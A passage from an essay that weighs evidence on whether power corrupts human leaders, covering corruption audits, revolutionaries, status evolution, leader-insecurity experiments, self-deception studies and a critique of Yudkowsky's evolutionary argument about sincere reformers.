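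The 94% figure applies only to the reduction that audits caused, not to all corruption. Auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined was missing, so an 8% reduction would still leave nearly 28% missing. Some of the remaining corruption may come from mayors whom no realistic penalty would deter, and some from mayors who did not expect another audit. A town had only about a 1.3% chance of being audited in any one lottery.

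### Revolutionaries and Washington

The best-known cases of corrupted idealism come from revolutions, and Yudkowsky relies on such cases in his evolutionary argument. They involve far more power than any mayor has, but there is no comparison group, and historians have to infer the leaders' original intentions from speeches and memoirs.

Maximilien Robespierre may be the clearest example of someone who changed. In May 1791, he urged the French assembly to abolish the death penalty. Three years later, he was a leading member of the government that ran the Terror, in which courts sent thousands of people to the guillotine. But he had already called for the king's execution in December 1792, more than seven months before he joined the Committee of Public Safety, which directed the Terror. When he made that call, France was at war and the monarchy had fallen. Fear of invasion and counter-revolution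 may have changed his position as much as power did.

Lenin's use of terror in office was less of a change. He wrote in 1901 that his movement had never rejected terror in principle, and he set up a secret police force about six weeks after taking power in 1917. Robert Mugabe, too, had said in 1976, while still a guerrilla leader, that votes must go together with guns. He spoke of reconciliation when he became Zimbabwe's leader in 1980, but within a few years his troops were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. Both men had spent years in prison or exile, which suggests real devotion to a cause but does not show that they would have spared people who stood in its way.

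Losing power can also be deadly. Robespierre's opponents arrested him on 27 July 1794 and guillotined him the next day. A ruler who expects that fate has a strong reason to stay in office, and each person he kills to stay there gives him more enemies to fear. He might behave this way even if he cared about the poor as much as he did at the start. To tell whether power had changed him, we would need to know what he would have done if he could have left office safely.

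George Washington could give up power safely. He resigned as commander of the American army in December 1783 and stepped down as president in 1797 after two terms. He had a large estate to return to and no reason to expect his successors to kill him, and giving up power made him one of the most admired men in the world. His example disproves the claim that power always corrupts, but we cannot know from it how he would have behaved if leaving had meant prison.

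Washington did not give up his power over enslaved people. He owned more than a hundred until he died, although his will provided for their freedom after his wife's death. When a woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household in 1796, he tried to get her back. A general judgment of his character would miss that he could be restrained in public office and still coercive at home, where law and custom supported him and giving up his power would have been expensive.

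Famous examples are also a poor guide to how often revolutionaries become tyrants. We remember the liberators who did because the contrast is so striking, and we remember Washington for the same reason. Nelson Mandela left office in 1999 after a single term, and many less famous leaders of independence movements lost elections and stepped down. To estimate the rate, historians would need to start with everyone who led a movement to power, including those whose later careers drew little attention.

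### How much is a change in the person?

No study measures how much misconduct in office is due to selection, incentives or personal change, and the proportions would differ between places like Copenhagen and rural Brazil. The field evidence is strongest for incentives and opportunities. Misconduct varies with elections, audits, local news and the powers of a post, often among people who otherwise seem similar. Selection also matters, but its measured effects are fairly modest, and it can make government more or less honest than the population it recruits from.

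A lasting change in character is the hardest explanation to test, because the change would have to persist after the person lost power. The results from Congress suggest that some misconduct depends on current power, since leaders' trades did better when their party controlled the chamber. But share returns are a poor measure of character, because a leader in the minority may be just as willing to exploit inside information but have less of it.

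Almost all of these studies measure money, contracts or absences, so a minister who stopped caring about the poor but kept honest accounts would look the same in the data as one who still cared. The studies give good reasons to expect more theft where nobody is watching, but much less evidence about whether officials who start out altruistic stop being so.

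## Why do people seek status, and does it spoil good intentions?

Many people who enter politics or run charities care more about being respected than getting rich. Someone who would never take a bribe might still harm a good cause to protect their rank in a group, whether that rank rests on respect or fear.

### How a taste for rank could evolve

Natural selection can favour a desire for status if people who have it tend to gain status, if status brings more surviving children, and if children partly inherit the desire. Anthropologists have closely studied whether status brings more surviving children among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men of their age, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. Men whom others respected for their skill or character also had more children, and fewer of those children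 died. Both kinds of men had more affairs and more support from allies, but they did not receive more food from others than their peers did. Allies and mates therefore seem to matter more than food for the Tsimane. UC Santa Barbara reports that marrying a younger wife was one of the most important links between a man's status and the size of his family.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, which mixes respect with power. Higher-status men had greater reproductive success (*r* = .19, 95% confidence interval .09 to .31). If we pick two men at random, the one with higher status will have greater reproductive success about 56% of the time. Status is much more weakly linked to reproduction in men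 than in other male primates, where the correlation between rank and mating success was .80.

Even a weak association between rank and reproductive success can matter over many generations. Suppose that men's desire for rank correlates at .3 with the rank they reach, and affects their reproductive success only through that rank. The desire then correlates with reproductive success at .3 × .19, or about .06. Suppose also that the standard deviation in number of children is 60% of the average, and that genes account for 30% of the variation in the desire. The average desire would rise by .06 × .6 × .3, or about .01 standard deviations per generation, or half that if selection acted only on men. At the slower rate, it would rise by one standard deviation in about 200 generations, or some 5,000 years.

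Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so selection cannot have been this steady. Ambition must often have harmed men as well, or helped their families less than it does in these 33 societies.

Despots are the most extreme case. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig argued that the men who could most easily harm others without punishment also kept the most women. *Evolved but Not Fixed* points out that emperors in ancient farming societies usually held their rank through force and fear. Some men used their power to keep harems, but large harems required states, which are far too recent to explain why people want rank.

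Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found that status mattered about as much for foragers (.18) as for farmers who used ploughs or similar technology (.18). They suggest that families with land to pass on may limit how many children they have, while the few men at the very top don't need to. Marriage rules probably matter too. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* compared 90 human populations and found that reproductive inequality varied little with how people got their food, perhaps because many farming societies require monogamy.

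Men can benefit from rank without wealth or an army. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, popularity in gift-giving games predicted which men had several wives.

### Why there is never enough rank

Rank depends on how a person compares with others, so no fixed amount of wealth can secure it. A man who owns ten cattle is the richest in the village only until someone else owns eleven. In a group of ten, nobody can move from fifth place to fourth unless somebody else moves down. Hunger, by contrast, ends after a meal because the amount of food a body needs does not depend on what the neighbours eat.

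The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how much effort this can use up. Suppose that *n* identical rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If each makes the best response to the others, each spends

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

and all of them together spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Two rivals spend half the value of the prize between them, and ten spend 90% of it, although there is still only one prize.

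In this model, each rival stops when the burden of further effort would outweigh the value of the extra chance of winning. They stop because of that burden, not because they are satisfied. A ruler who can shift the burden to taxpayers or soldiers therefore has much less reason to stop.

Competition for status continues after someone wins it. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how alpha male chimpanzees must constantly watch for challengers. But admiration is easier to share than command, because people can earn it in different fields. For example, a camp can admire one person as its best hunter and another as its best storyteller.

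### Dominance and prestige

Chimpanzees gain rank mainly by frightening each other and recruiting allies. Humans do this too, and researchers call it dominance. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White tried to explain why people also defer to those they do not fear.

According to one evolutionary explanation, people want to be admired because admirers were useful to their ancestors. A young hunter does better by copying the best hunter than by copying someone at random, so natural selection favoured people who could pick out the right people to copy. But learning a difficult skill takes time close to an expert, and the expert has no obvious reason to put up with a crowd of learners. Learners who praised the expert, did favours and gave way in arguments got better access. The expert then had prestige, which is rank that others give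 freely and can take away.

People can gain influence by being forceful or by being respected, at least among strangers. In a 2013 experiment by Joey Cheng and colleagues, which Maner and Case describe, people wrote down their own answers to a problem and then solved it in small groups. Members whom others rated as forceful and members whom others respected both pulled the group's answer towards their own. The two ratings were unrelated, so forceful members were no more or less respected than others on average.

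Dominance seems to bring status only for a short time. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) summarises a study that followed student groups over a semester. Dominant students had high status at first but lost this advantage within weeks, while prestige raised a student's status more and more. Status also raised prestige, so people may respect leaders partly because they are already leaders.

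Some researchers doubt that dominance has much effect on human rank. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022) review the evidence in *Dominance in Humans* and conclude that dominance is important and separate from prestige. Von Rueden and Jaeggi are more cautious about separating the two, because each can be a source of the other. Large men, for example, can hurt people, and others also prefer them as leaders and allies.

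People who want to control others also tend to want to be admired. In studies by Jon Maner's laboratory, the two desires correlated at between about .30 and .65, so reformers don't divide neatly into those who want control and those who want admiration.

### Foragers who bring down their bosses

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that for most of prehistory, people stopped ambitious members of their group from becoming tyrants. In many foraging bands, people mock a man who gives orders, and then ignore him. If he persists, they move away, and in the worst cases they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak combine to dominate the strong.

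Hunters among the !Kung of the Kalahari are not allowed to brag about their success, Adrian Jaeggi explains in *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016), an Emory University press release. According to Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues in *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (2024), Boehm and his colleagues looked at 48 small-scale societies in 1993 and found evidence in 80% of them that groups had acted together to remove an overbearing leader. That figure doesn't measure how often would-be bosses succeeded, because one memorable killing could be enough for a society to count.

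People are still more willing to band together against dominant leaders than against prestigious ones, as Ronay and colleagues found across three studies with 1,246 people. In the first, 352 students in 58 groups played the committee of an advertising firm whose head needed their votes for a merger. Participants trusted dominant leaders less and gossiped about them more, and both helped to explain the opposition. Gossip is a fairly safe way to find out who else is unhappy before anyone has to speak up.

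Maner and Case claim that until the end of the last ice age, human rank depended almost entirely on prestige. Von Rueden and Jaeggi describe far more variety among the foragers on record. Nomadic bands often decide by consensus, but in some Australian groups old men held power and had many wives, and settled foragers on the west coast of North America had chiefs. The foragers who survived into modern times may also be unusually egalitarian, because farmers had taken the richer land.

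The correlation of .18 among foragers suggests that Boehm's bands limited men's power over others more than the benefits of high rank. A man could have more children than his neighbours if they admired him, even if nobody obeyed him. Boehm's account also assumes that the desire to dominate survived, since otherwise the group would have had nothing to suppress. If he is right, people inherited a desire for high rank and had good reason to pursue it by being useful.

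### Competing to appear generous

When people can choose whom to hunt with, marry or follow, generosity becomes a way to compete. Biologists call this competitive altruism, although the motive may not be altruistic. Von Rueden and Jaeggi list generosity among the usual sources of rank, and note that the best hunters among foragers attract more allies and food-sharing partners.

This competition can increase giving. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* found that arousing people's desire for power could make them more generous, depending on whether anyone else was present. This is consistent with the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which found that feeling powerful had a larger effect on visible help, and with research on social class that found a gap between public and private giving.

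Concern for reputation also affects whom people help. A study summarised by Ethical Psychology found that people more concerned about their reputation were more likely to help someone with little power, because they thought this was better proof of good character. But this concern could also lead a donor to pass over an equally needy person whose story is less moving.

A simple model shows how one desire can have both effects. Suppose that a mayor values a project at

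*ab* + *sv* − *c*

where *b* is the benefit to residents, *a* is how much she cares about it, *v* is the admiration the project brings, *s* is how much she wants admiration, and *c* is the effort it takes. She has time for one project at most. Repairing the drains brings residents a benefit of 100 but earns only 10 in admiration, because nobody sees drains. A new hall brings a benefit of 40 and earns 100 in admiration. Either project costs her 120.

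| Mayor | Value of drains | Value of hall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares moderately (*a* = 1), ignores status (*s* = 0) | −20 | −80 | Neither |
| Cares moderately (*a* = 1), wants status (*s* = 1) | −10 | 20 | Hall |
| Cares more (*a* = 1.3), ignores status (*s* = 0) | 10 | −68 | Drains |
| Cares more (*a* = 1.3), wants status (*s* = 1) | 20 | 32 | Hall |

The desire for status leads the moderately caring mayor to build a hall instead of doing nothing, so residents gain 40. It leads the more caring mayor to build the hall instead of repairing the drains, which leaves residents 60 worse off than the repairs would have. The desire for status doesn't reduce how much either mayor cares about residents. Only a mayor with *a* above 1.5 would repair the drains despite the admiration she would get for building the hall.

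### Leaders who might lose their position

Building the wrong project is a fairly mild failure. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) tested whether leaders would knowingly harm their own group to stay in charge.

The researchers first measured how much each participant wanted dominance, using statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", and how much each wanted admiration. They then assigned people to one of three conditions. Some became leaders who directed a group task, evaluated the other members and decided how to distribute the rewards. Others had the same role but heard that the group might reassign roles depending on how everyone performed. The rest were in groups where everyone had equal authority.

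In one experiment, the leader assigned people to jobs in a puzzle-building task. The useful jobs were giving instructions and building the puzzle, while the timer only held a stopwatch. The experimenter mentioned in passing that one member was especially good at the task. Leaders who wanted dominance and could lose their position tended to make that member the timer. In another experiment, leaders were told that too many people had turned up, and leaders like these tended to send away the skilled member and keep one who was bad at the task. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to themselves.

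Most leaders in the five experiments did what was good for the group. Leaders who wanted dominance also did so when their position was secure. Those who wanted admiration shared the clues and gave the skilled member an influential job, even when they could lose their position. When the group faced a rival group, even leaders who wanted dominance and could lose their position did not behave selfishly.

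Maner's laboratory has since found similar results with other methods. In three experiments in Mead and Maner's *On keeping your enemies close*, insecure leaders who wanted dominance stayed near a talented subordinate. In one experiment, these leaders placed their chairs about 5 inches from the subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches among people with equal authority. In later experiments by Case and Maner, such leaders gave a maths task to a talented student of English and creative writing, and kept skilled members from making friends in the group.

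Feenstra, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Antecedents of leaders' power sharing*, found across five studies that insecurity makes leaders less willing to share power, partly because of distrust. Feenstra, Stoker and Walter (2022), in *Macht en leiderschap*, found that the harm was greatest among leaders who scored high on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. The University of Groningen's *The fear of losing power deters leaders from delegating* adds that insecure leaders tend to exclude senior staff in particular from important decisions, although senior staff presumably give the most valuable advice. In research described in Rice Business' *Unstable leaders mistrust coworkers*, powerful managers who thought their jobs were insecure distrusted their subordinates more than those who felt secure.

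These studies support the general idea, but none repeats the 2010 experiments exactly. The original results depend on a particular combination of personality and circumstances, which is hard to estimate from small samples. They are also a run of successes from one laboratory, so the objection that Gregory Francis raised against Piff's seven studies could be raised here too. The leaders also controlled rewards, so some may have been protecting that control rather than their rank. I trust the finding that insecurity makes leaders suspicious more than the finding that it makes them send away their best people.

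Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. Their experiments support this only for abuses that protect a leader's position. The leaders in Bendahan's study were in no danger of losing their positions, yet many still took their followers' money.

Some of this behaviour also seems to come before power. In experiments by Case, Mead and Maner, groups had no leader yet, but any member might become one. People who wanted dominance spread negative gossip and disrupted the group's communication, apparently because disorder gave them a better chance of rising.

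### Power without admiration

A person with power but little need for approval might do some good things that an admired person would avoid. In experiments with 824 people, Hadar and colleagues found that those in high-power roles were more willing to risk their reputation to help than those in high-status roles. In one experiment, the high-power group was also more willing than people with low power or low status. In a separate study of Twitter (*N* = 1,135), users with higher status took longer to speak up on behalf of others.

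The Twitter result may have other causes, since prominent users have more followers to offend and may check their facts more carefully. But it fits the experiments, and it suggests that respect doesn't always make people behave better. Speaking up is most valuable when few others have done so, which is also when an admired person has the most to lose.

*Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* describes a survey of 78 American employees and an experiment with 142 people. In both, powerful people helped others less if they lacked status, but status made no such difference among people with little power. The samples are small for a result of this kind. If it holds up, officials are most likely to be unhelpful when they control something people need and feel that those people look down on them.

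### When does the desire for status help?

Seeking status helps most when admirers can see who benefits. If residents knew how many homes the drains protected, and their admiration for repairing the drains rose from 10 to just over 40, both status-seeking mayors in the example would choose the repairs, even if their motives did not improve.

However, making leaders' decisions public can sometimes make those decisions worse. *To lead or to be liked* reports five experiments with 1,110 people, in which leaders who wanted prestige had to choose between what their group preferred and what would make it perform best. They chose what they thought was best for performance when deciding in private, but went with the group's preference in public. For decisions like these, it may be better to let leaders choose privately and publish the results later, so that they earn respect for how things turn out.

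The desire for dominance is harder to put to good use. In laboratory experiments, leaders who wanted dominance did no harm when their position was secure or when their group had a rival. But secure leaders have less reason to please anyone, and leaders who are secure only while their group has an enemy have a motive to find one. Maner and Case note that groups in conflict tend to prefer dominant leaders, which would strengthen that motive.

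Status displaces a good aim when the two require different actions and the person chooses status. A clear case is a reformer who keeps leading a movement that would do better under somebody else. She may sincerely believe that the cause needs her, as theories of evolved self-deception would predict. Her speeches and long hours would look much the same whether she wanted the cause to succeed or wanted to be the one who led it, so her treatment of a talented deputy would be better evidence of her motive.

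## Did evolution make sincere reformers who abuse power once they have it?

Some reformers sincerely mean their promises but break them once in office. In October 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that natural selection produced such people because those who sincerely condemned corrupt rulers and later became corrupt themselves had more children than liars or leaders who stayed honest. His argument has five steps.

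1. A man who used power to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat left more descendants than a man who didn't.
2. Nobody would have put him in charge if he had announced that he planned to do this.
3. He could have lied about his reasons, but people are imperfect liars and others might have noticed.
4. Selection therefore favoured men who honestly believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that the good of the tribe required their overthrow.
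5. Selection also favoured men who enjoyed power once they had it and thought its privileges fair. To such a man, several wives seem a just reward for his work, and his own children seem to deserve more help than other people's.

Yudkowsky concluded that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", and that the rest of us should assume we share their weakness. The young revolutionary in his example instead thinks that the present rulers are unusually bad people and that he would do better in their place.

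### A response without a plan

Yudkowsky thinks the revolutionary's brain already contains the capacity to enjoy power, but that the revolutionary has never had enough power to discover this, and that knowing about it would only give him something to hide. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the revolutionary secretly wants wives and has hidden this from himself. He describes living things as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", meaning that they have responses which helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not work out how to have the most descendants. A six-year-old, for example, has no plan, even an unconscious one, to fall in love at sixteen. That response develops later, when the conditions for it arrive.

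The argument compares the sincere reformer who later abuses power with two rivals. He does better than a liar because people believe him. Exploiting his position then gives him an advantage over a sincere reformer who stays honest. Both sincere reformers mean what they say, so followers cannot tell them apart beforehand, and sincerity gives neither an advantage over the other. Evidence that sincerity persuades people therefore supports the argument's first four steps but not the fifth, which needs evidence that abusing power benefited the abuser and that people's desires change when they gain power.

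### Do people come to believe what helps them persuade?

The biologist Robert Trivers had long argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that someone who believes a false story shows none of the signs that give away a conscious liar. Believing it also takes less mental effort than keeping up a lie, and if the truth comes out, others may punish an honest mistake less severely. An experiment in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* supports the claim about effort, although it relied on participants' own reports of how hard they were thinking.

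Self-deception seems to require a person to both know the truth and not know it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind keeps some memories and attitudes out of consciousness, so one part can hold information that another lacks. Yudkowsky's revolutionary does not need such a division. He may be right about the old rulers, and his mistake is about what he will do in ten years.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and could win money by estimating accurately. The estimates averaged 62.0% among people who expected to persuade interviewers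 and 57.8% among the others. Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%.

The gap was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out one very pessimistic participant. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, and the two experiments together give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percentage points for the gap.

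To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave the contestants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident by luck alone. Each contestant then met four interviewers and told each one, in a single sentence, their own chance of being in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, interviewers rated that chance about 0.32 points higher. The prospect of persuading someone had raised confidence by about 4 to 6 points, which would have raised an interviewer's estimate by only 1 or 2 points. A politician with years to make an impression might gain more.

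Some interviewers first had a short lesson in spotting lies. These sessions should have been the best test of the theory, because sincerity is most useful when listeners can detect insincerity. But by chance, very few contestants in them got misleading feedback, so the researchers could not separate confidence from ability. Taken at face value, the results show no advantage from confidence in these sessions.

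Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found much the same as the main experiment. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance, looked for information in ways that brought them flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. Outside the laboratory, Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because people whom others overrate may come to overrate themselves. Scientific American describes a study of teenage boys in which overconfidence about sport predicted later popularity, but overconfidence about intelligence did not.

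These studies concern how people rate their own abilities, but a reformer has to believe in a cause. The best evidence on how people come to hold such beliefs is from debating competitions. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at tournaments that assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Hearing an hour of opposing arguments did not noticeably weaken these effects. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher.

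The effects in these competitions were only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies. Being assigned a side also had only a weak effect on how debaters divided money between charities. So arguing for a cause seems to change what people think is true more than what they are willing to fund. Debaters were swayed partly because they put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when judging the question. People could make that mistake without any adaptation for deceiving others.

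### What the critics of self-deception doubt

Two of the responses published alongside von Hippel and Trivers's article bear on Yudkowsky's third step. *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) points out that research contradicts the claim that people are good at detecting lies. If listeners rarely notice a lie, a liar does nearly as well as a sincere person, and selection would do little to favour sincerity. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people have a modest ability to detect lies, and members of a foraging band had years to compare each other's words with their actions, whereas participants in most experiments have minutes. But people who have known someone for years can also judge him by his past behaviour, however sincere he sounds.

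*Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) argues that if self-deceived speakers gained at their listeners' expense, selection should also have favoured listeners who resisted them. People who had seen one sincere rebel become a bully would benefit from distrusting the next one's sincerity. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec similarly object that the theory doesn't address whether self-deceived speech is credible. Sincerity might still be an advantage, just as camouflage still helps some prey despite sharp-eyed predators, but the advantage would be smaller than the theory suggests.

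Self-deception may also have nothing to do with an audience. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that it could have evolved because it directly benefits the person. For example, a man who overestimates his chances may keep trying for longer. McKay and colleagues suggest that people make some self-deceptive statements as signals to themselves, to confirm that they are who they would like to be. On either view, sincere, self-flattering reformers could be common even if past revolutionaries never gained by fooling their followers. The experiments show that the prospect of an audience raises confidence, which favours Trivers's explanation, but they cannot show why the tendency evolved.

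### Would abuse have paid in a foraging band?

When Yudkowsky first thought of his explanation, in about 1995, he pictured a tribe with a chief. He did not yet know that many hunter-gatherer bands have no chief and put pressure on any man who tries to become one. In the 2008 essay he calls the absence of chiefs a much more important objection than the suspicion that Stalin never meant well, and he accepts that his story needs retelling to fit real bands. He replies that people do enjoy power over others, and that this enjoyment must have an evolutionary explanation based on how hunter-gatherers lived.

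That reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the original argument. People might enjoy power because it helped their ancestors in many ways, even if there was no history of revolutions followed by abuse. The evidence on foragers also only partly supports the fifth step. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that high-status men among foragers had more reproductive success, but much of that status may have come from respect, and Boehm found that bands often turned on men who tried to dominate them.

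A rough calculation shows which part of the objection does the damage. Let *f* be the share of men who ever gain power, *c* the chance that the group kills or drives out a leader who abuses it, *g* the extra children that successful abuse brings, and *h* the children a leader loses if the group turns on him. Measure *g* and *h* in average-sized families. A man with a tendency to abuse power then has an average advantage over a man without it of

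*f* × [(1 − *c*)*g* − *c* × *h*]

Suppose first that groups never punish abuse, that abuse doubles the number of children a leader has (*g* = 1), and that only 1 man in 100 ever gains power. The tendency to abuse power then carries a 1% advantage. A gene with a steady 1% advantage can spread from 1% of a population to 99% in about 900 generations, or some 23,000 years. If only men benefit, it takes about twice as long. No single gene determines whether someone abuses power, but the example shows that selection could have shaped how people respond to power even if few ever had much.

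Punishment matters more than the scarcity of chiefs. If a punished leader loses a whole family's worth of children (*h* = 1), the advantage of abusing power disappears once the group punishes half of all abusers. In a band that tolerates only small privileges, the gain from abuse might be a fifth of a family, and the advantage then disappears once the group punishes one abuser in six. So Yudkowsky's argument can hold even if chiefs are scarce, but it fails if the band reliably removes bullies.

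A version that fits real bands better might start with a man who is genuinely angry at a bully and organises the others against him. Afterwards the organiser has a little more influence, and he accepts a slightly better share of meat or has an affair that nobody dares to object to. He stops there because the coalition that removed the bully could remove him too. If the tendency evolved this way, it would be a tendency to take whatever the group will tolerate, and a modern ruler with an army and a treasury has no such group around him to set a limit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly suggested that corruption happens when a mechanism for making the most of a little power suddenly has a lot of power to use.

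Farming societies did have powerful chiefs and kings, and selection has had about ten thousand years to act since farming began. But a king usually inherited his throne or took it by force, so he had less need to convince anyone of his good intentions.

### Tyrants who did not want luxury

Another commenter objected that the explanation fails for the worst cases. Hitler and Stalin had almost total power and used it mainly to get more power and to hurt people they regarded as enemies. Neither kept a harem, and Hitler had no known children. Stalin reportedly refused to exchange a captured German field marshal for his eldest son, who died in a concentration camp.

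Yudkowsky's distinction between adaptations and goals partly explains how an ascetic tyrant could have an evolved love of power. If selection gave people a taste for power because power helped their ancestors have children, a person can want power without ever using it for that purpose. Similarly, people like sugar because ripe fruit was good for their ancestors, and they still like it in fizzy drinks.

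However, this answer weakens the argument in another way. If the argument fits both rulers who keep harems and rulers who don't, then how rulers treat women and their own children is no evidence for or against it. The harems and favoured children in Yudkowsky's fifth step were also the only part of his story that distinguished it from a general love of power.

Hitler and Stalin may have carried out ideas they held before taking office. Hitler published his hatred of Jews in the 1920s. A third commenter made this point about ideals in general, asking whether Stalin, before he had power, would have objected to sending opponents to camps for the sake of communism. If not, power let him act on his ideals without changing them. Yudkowsky accepts that Stalin's intentions may never have been good.

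### Does everyone respond to power in the same way?

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought Yudkowsky assumed too much similarity between people. Selection can maintain several types of people at once. Liars, for example, may do well while they are rare, because most people are trusting, but do badly once they are common enough to make everyone suspicious. A population could then contain liars, sincere reformers who change once they have power, and sincere reformers who don't. Which type ends up in power would depend on how people get there, and Shulman suggested that Silicon Valley promotes different types of people than the Chinese state does.

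Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't heard that all Silicon Valley chief executives were wise and benevolent, and that he had never said the temptation was impossible to resist. He thought the tendency to become corrupt was universal among humans. Shulman pointed out that generosity in economic games is partly heritable, so we should expect people's responses to power to vary too.

The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues are consistent with both views. Power made even honest leaders more selfish, but the ranking of leaders from least to most selfish mostly stayed the same. A universal tendency can therefore leave large, stable differences between people, which matter a great deal when choosing a leader.

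### Simpler explanations

Yudkowsky says readers can call his explanation a just-so story if they must, meaning one that somebody made up to fit a fact they already knew. Yudkowsky knew that revolutionaries often become tyrants before he thought of a reason, so his explanation's fit with that fact is weak evidence that it is right.

Power may also corrupt people less than it seems to because, as Klaas warns, powerful people can look worse than they are. Stuart Armstrong went further in a comment on Yudkowsky's second essay. He wrote that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. On this view, people in power behave as they always have, but the effect of their behaviour on everyone else changes.

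Even if people really do change once they gain power, evolution may not have selected for that change. Control over resources helps with almost any goal, so an intelligent creature would want it even without a special desire for it. One commenter said that petty officials who misuse their authority are like bored animals testing what they can get away with. People could also learn to feel entitled. If everyone laughs at a minister's jokes and moves aside for her for years, she may come to think she deserves this treatment.

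Yudkowsky asks anyone who rejects his explanation to offer another evolutionary one. Humans also evolved a general ability to learn which actions bring rewards, and this ability could make a minister corrupt without any specific adaptation for power. His request is reasonable, but it does not favour his explanation over the others.

He also describes a personal experience. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote his own account and realised that he could present only his side and make the reporter look bad, with nobody to contradict him. The thought alone gave him an unexpected burst of pleasure, which he compares to the pleasure of discovery, and he needed a few minutes to suppress it. This fits the idea of a response triggered by opportunity, but the reporter had just hurt him, so the pleasure may have come from the prospect of revenge. He had also believed in his theory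 for over ten years, which makes him more likely to have interpreted the feeling as a taste for power.

### What would tell these accounts apart?

Yudkowsky's argument implies that reformers are sincere before they gain power, that what they want changes afterwards, that they do not expect this change, and that their abuses favour partners and children. The table compares these implications with those of three rival explanations.

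| | Evolved response to power | Liars seek power | Same motives, more opportunity | Learned entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere beforehand? | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Do wants change? | Yes, soon after gaining power | No | No | Yes, over years |
| Whom does abuse favour? | Partners and children | Whoever the liar always meant to favour | Whoever the person always favoured | Whoever local custom allows |
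| Does the person foresee it? | No | Yes | Often | No |

Yudkowsky's account and a general love of control would lead to the same predictions except about who benefits from the abuse of power, so we would need to test that prediction to tell the two explanations apart.

Researchers have tested sincerity only indirectly, through the experiments on persuasion and debating. Nobody in these experiments went on to hold power, so the experiments don't show whether people who abuse power were sincere before they had it.

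The evidence that power changes what people want is mixed, because unchanged motives could explain most of the extra selfishness in Bendahan's game. How quickly people change could distinguish an evolved response from learned entitlement. Some leaders in the game became more selfish within minutes, too quickly for years of flattery to be the cause, but they may have wanted the money all along.

The studies of officials in India, Brazil and Italy did not compare favours to relatives with other kinds of abuse. Favours to relatives would be weak evidence in any case, because in many societies people expect help from family members in office. A better test would be whether officials favour their children even where custom condemns it, compared with similar people who narrowly failed to win office.

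The prediction about foresight would be the easiest to test, but none of the experiments described so far has tested it. Researchers could pay people to predict privately how they would divide money if they became leaders, then randomly make some of them leaders. If Yudkowsky is right, leaders should be more selfish than they predicted, and the gap should be wider for those with more power. Bendahan and colleagues came close, but they asked participants what a responsible leader should do, not what they expected to do themselves.

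### Distrusting your own reasons for taking power

A day after the first essay, Yudkowsky drew a practical rule from it in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which generalises the revolutionary's case. People may have evolved to act for what they believe is the good of others, while their actions trigger other tendencies that benefit themselves. Yudkowsky says a person in this position should ask, "What if I'm running on corrupted hardware?" The revolutionary's judgement that he ought to take over will feel to him like a plain fact about the world. But if his brain would reach that judgement whether or not it was true, his certainty is poor evidence for it.

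Suppose that 5 out of every 100 plans to seize power would benefit people, and that 90% of these good plans look good to the planner. If the planner has sound judgement, perhaps only 5% of the bad plans look good too, so about half of the plans that look good are good. If the planner's judgement is biased and 60% of the bad plans look good, only 7% of the plans that look good are good, but the planner feels just as certain about them.

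Yudkowsky's rule is that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He chose "would" over "seems to" because, if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their own case it really was.

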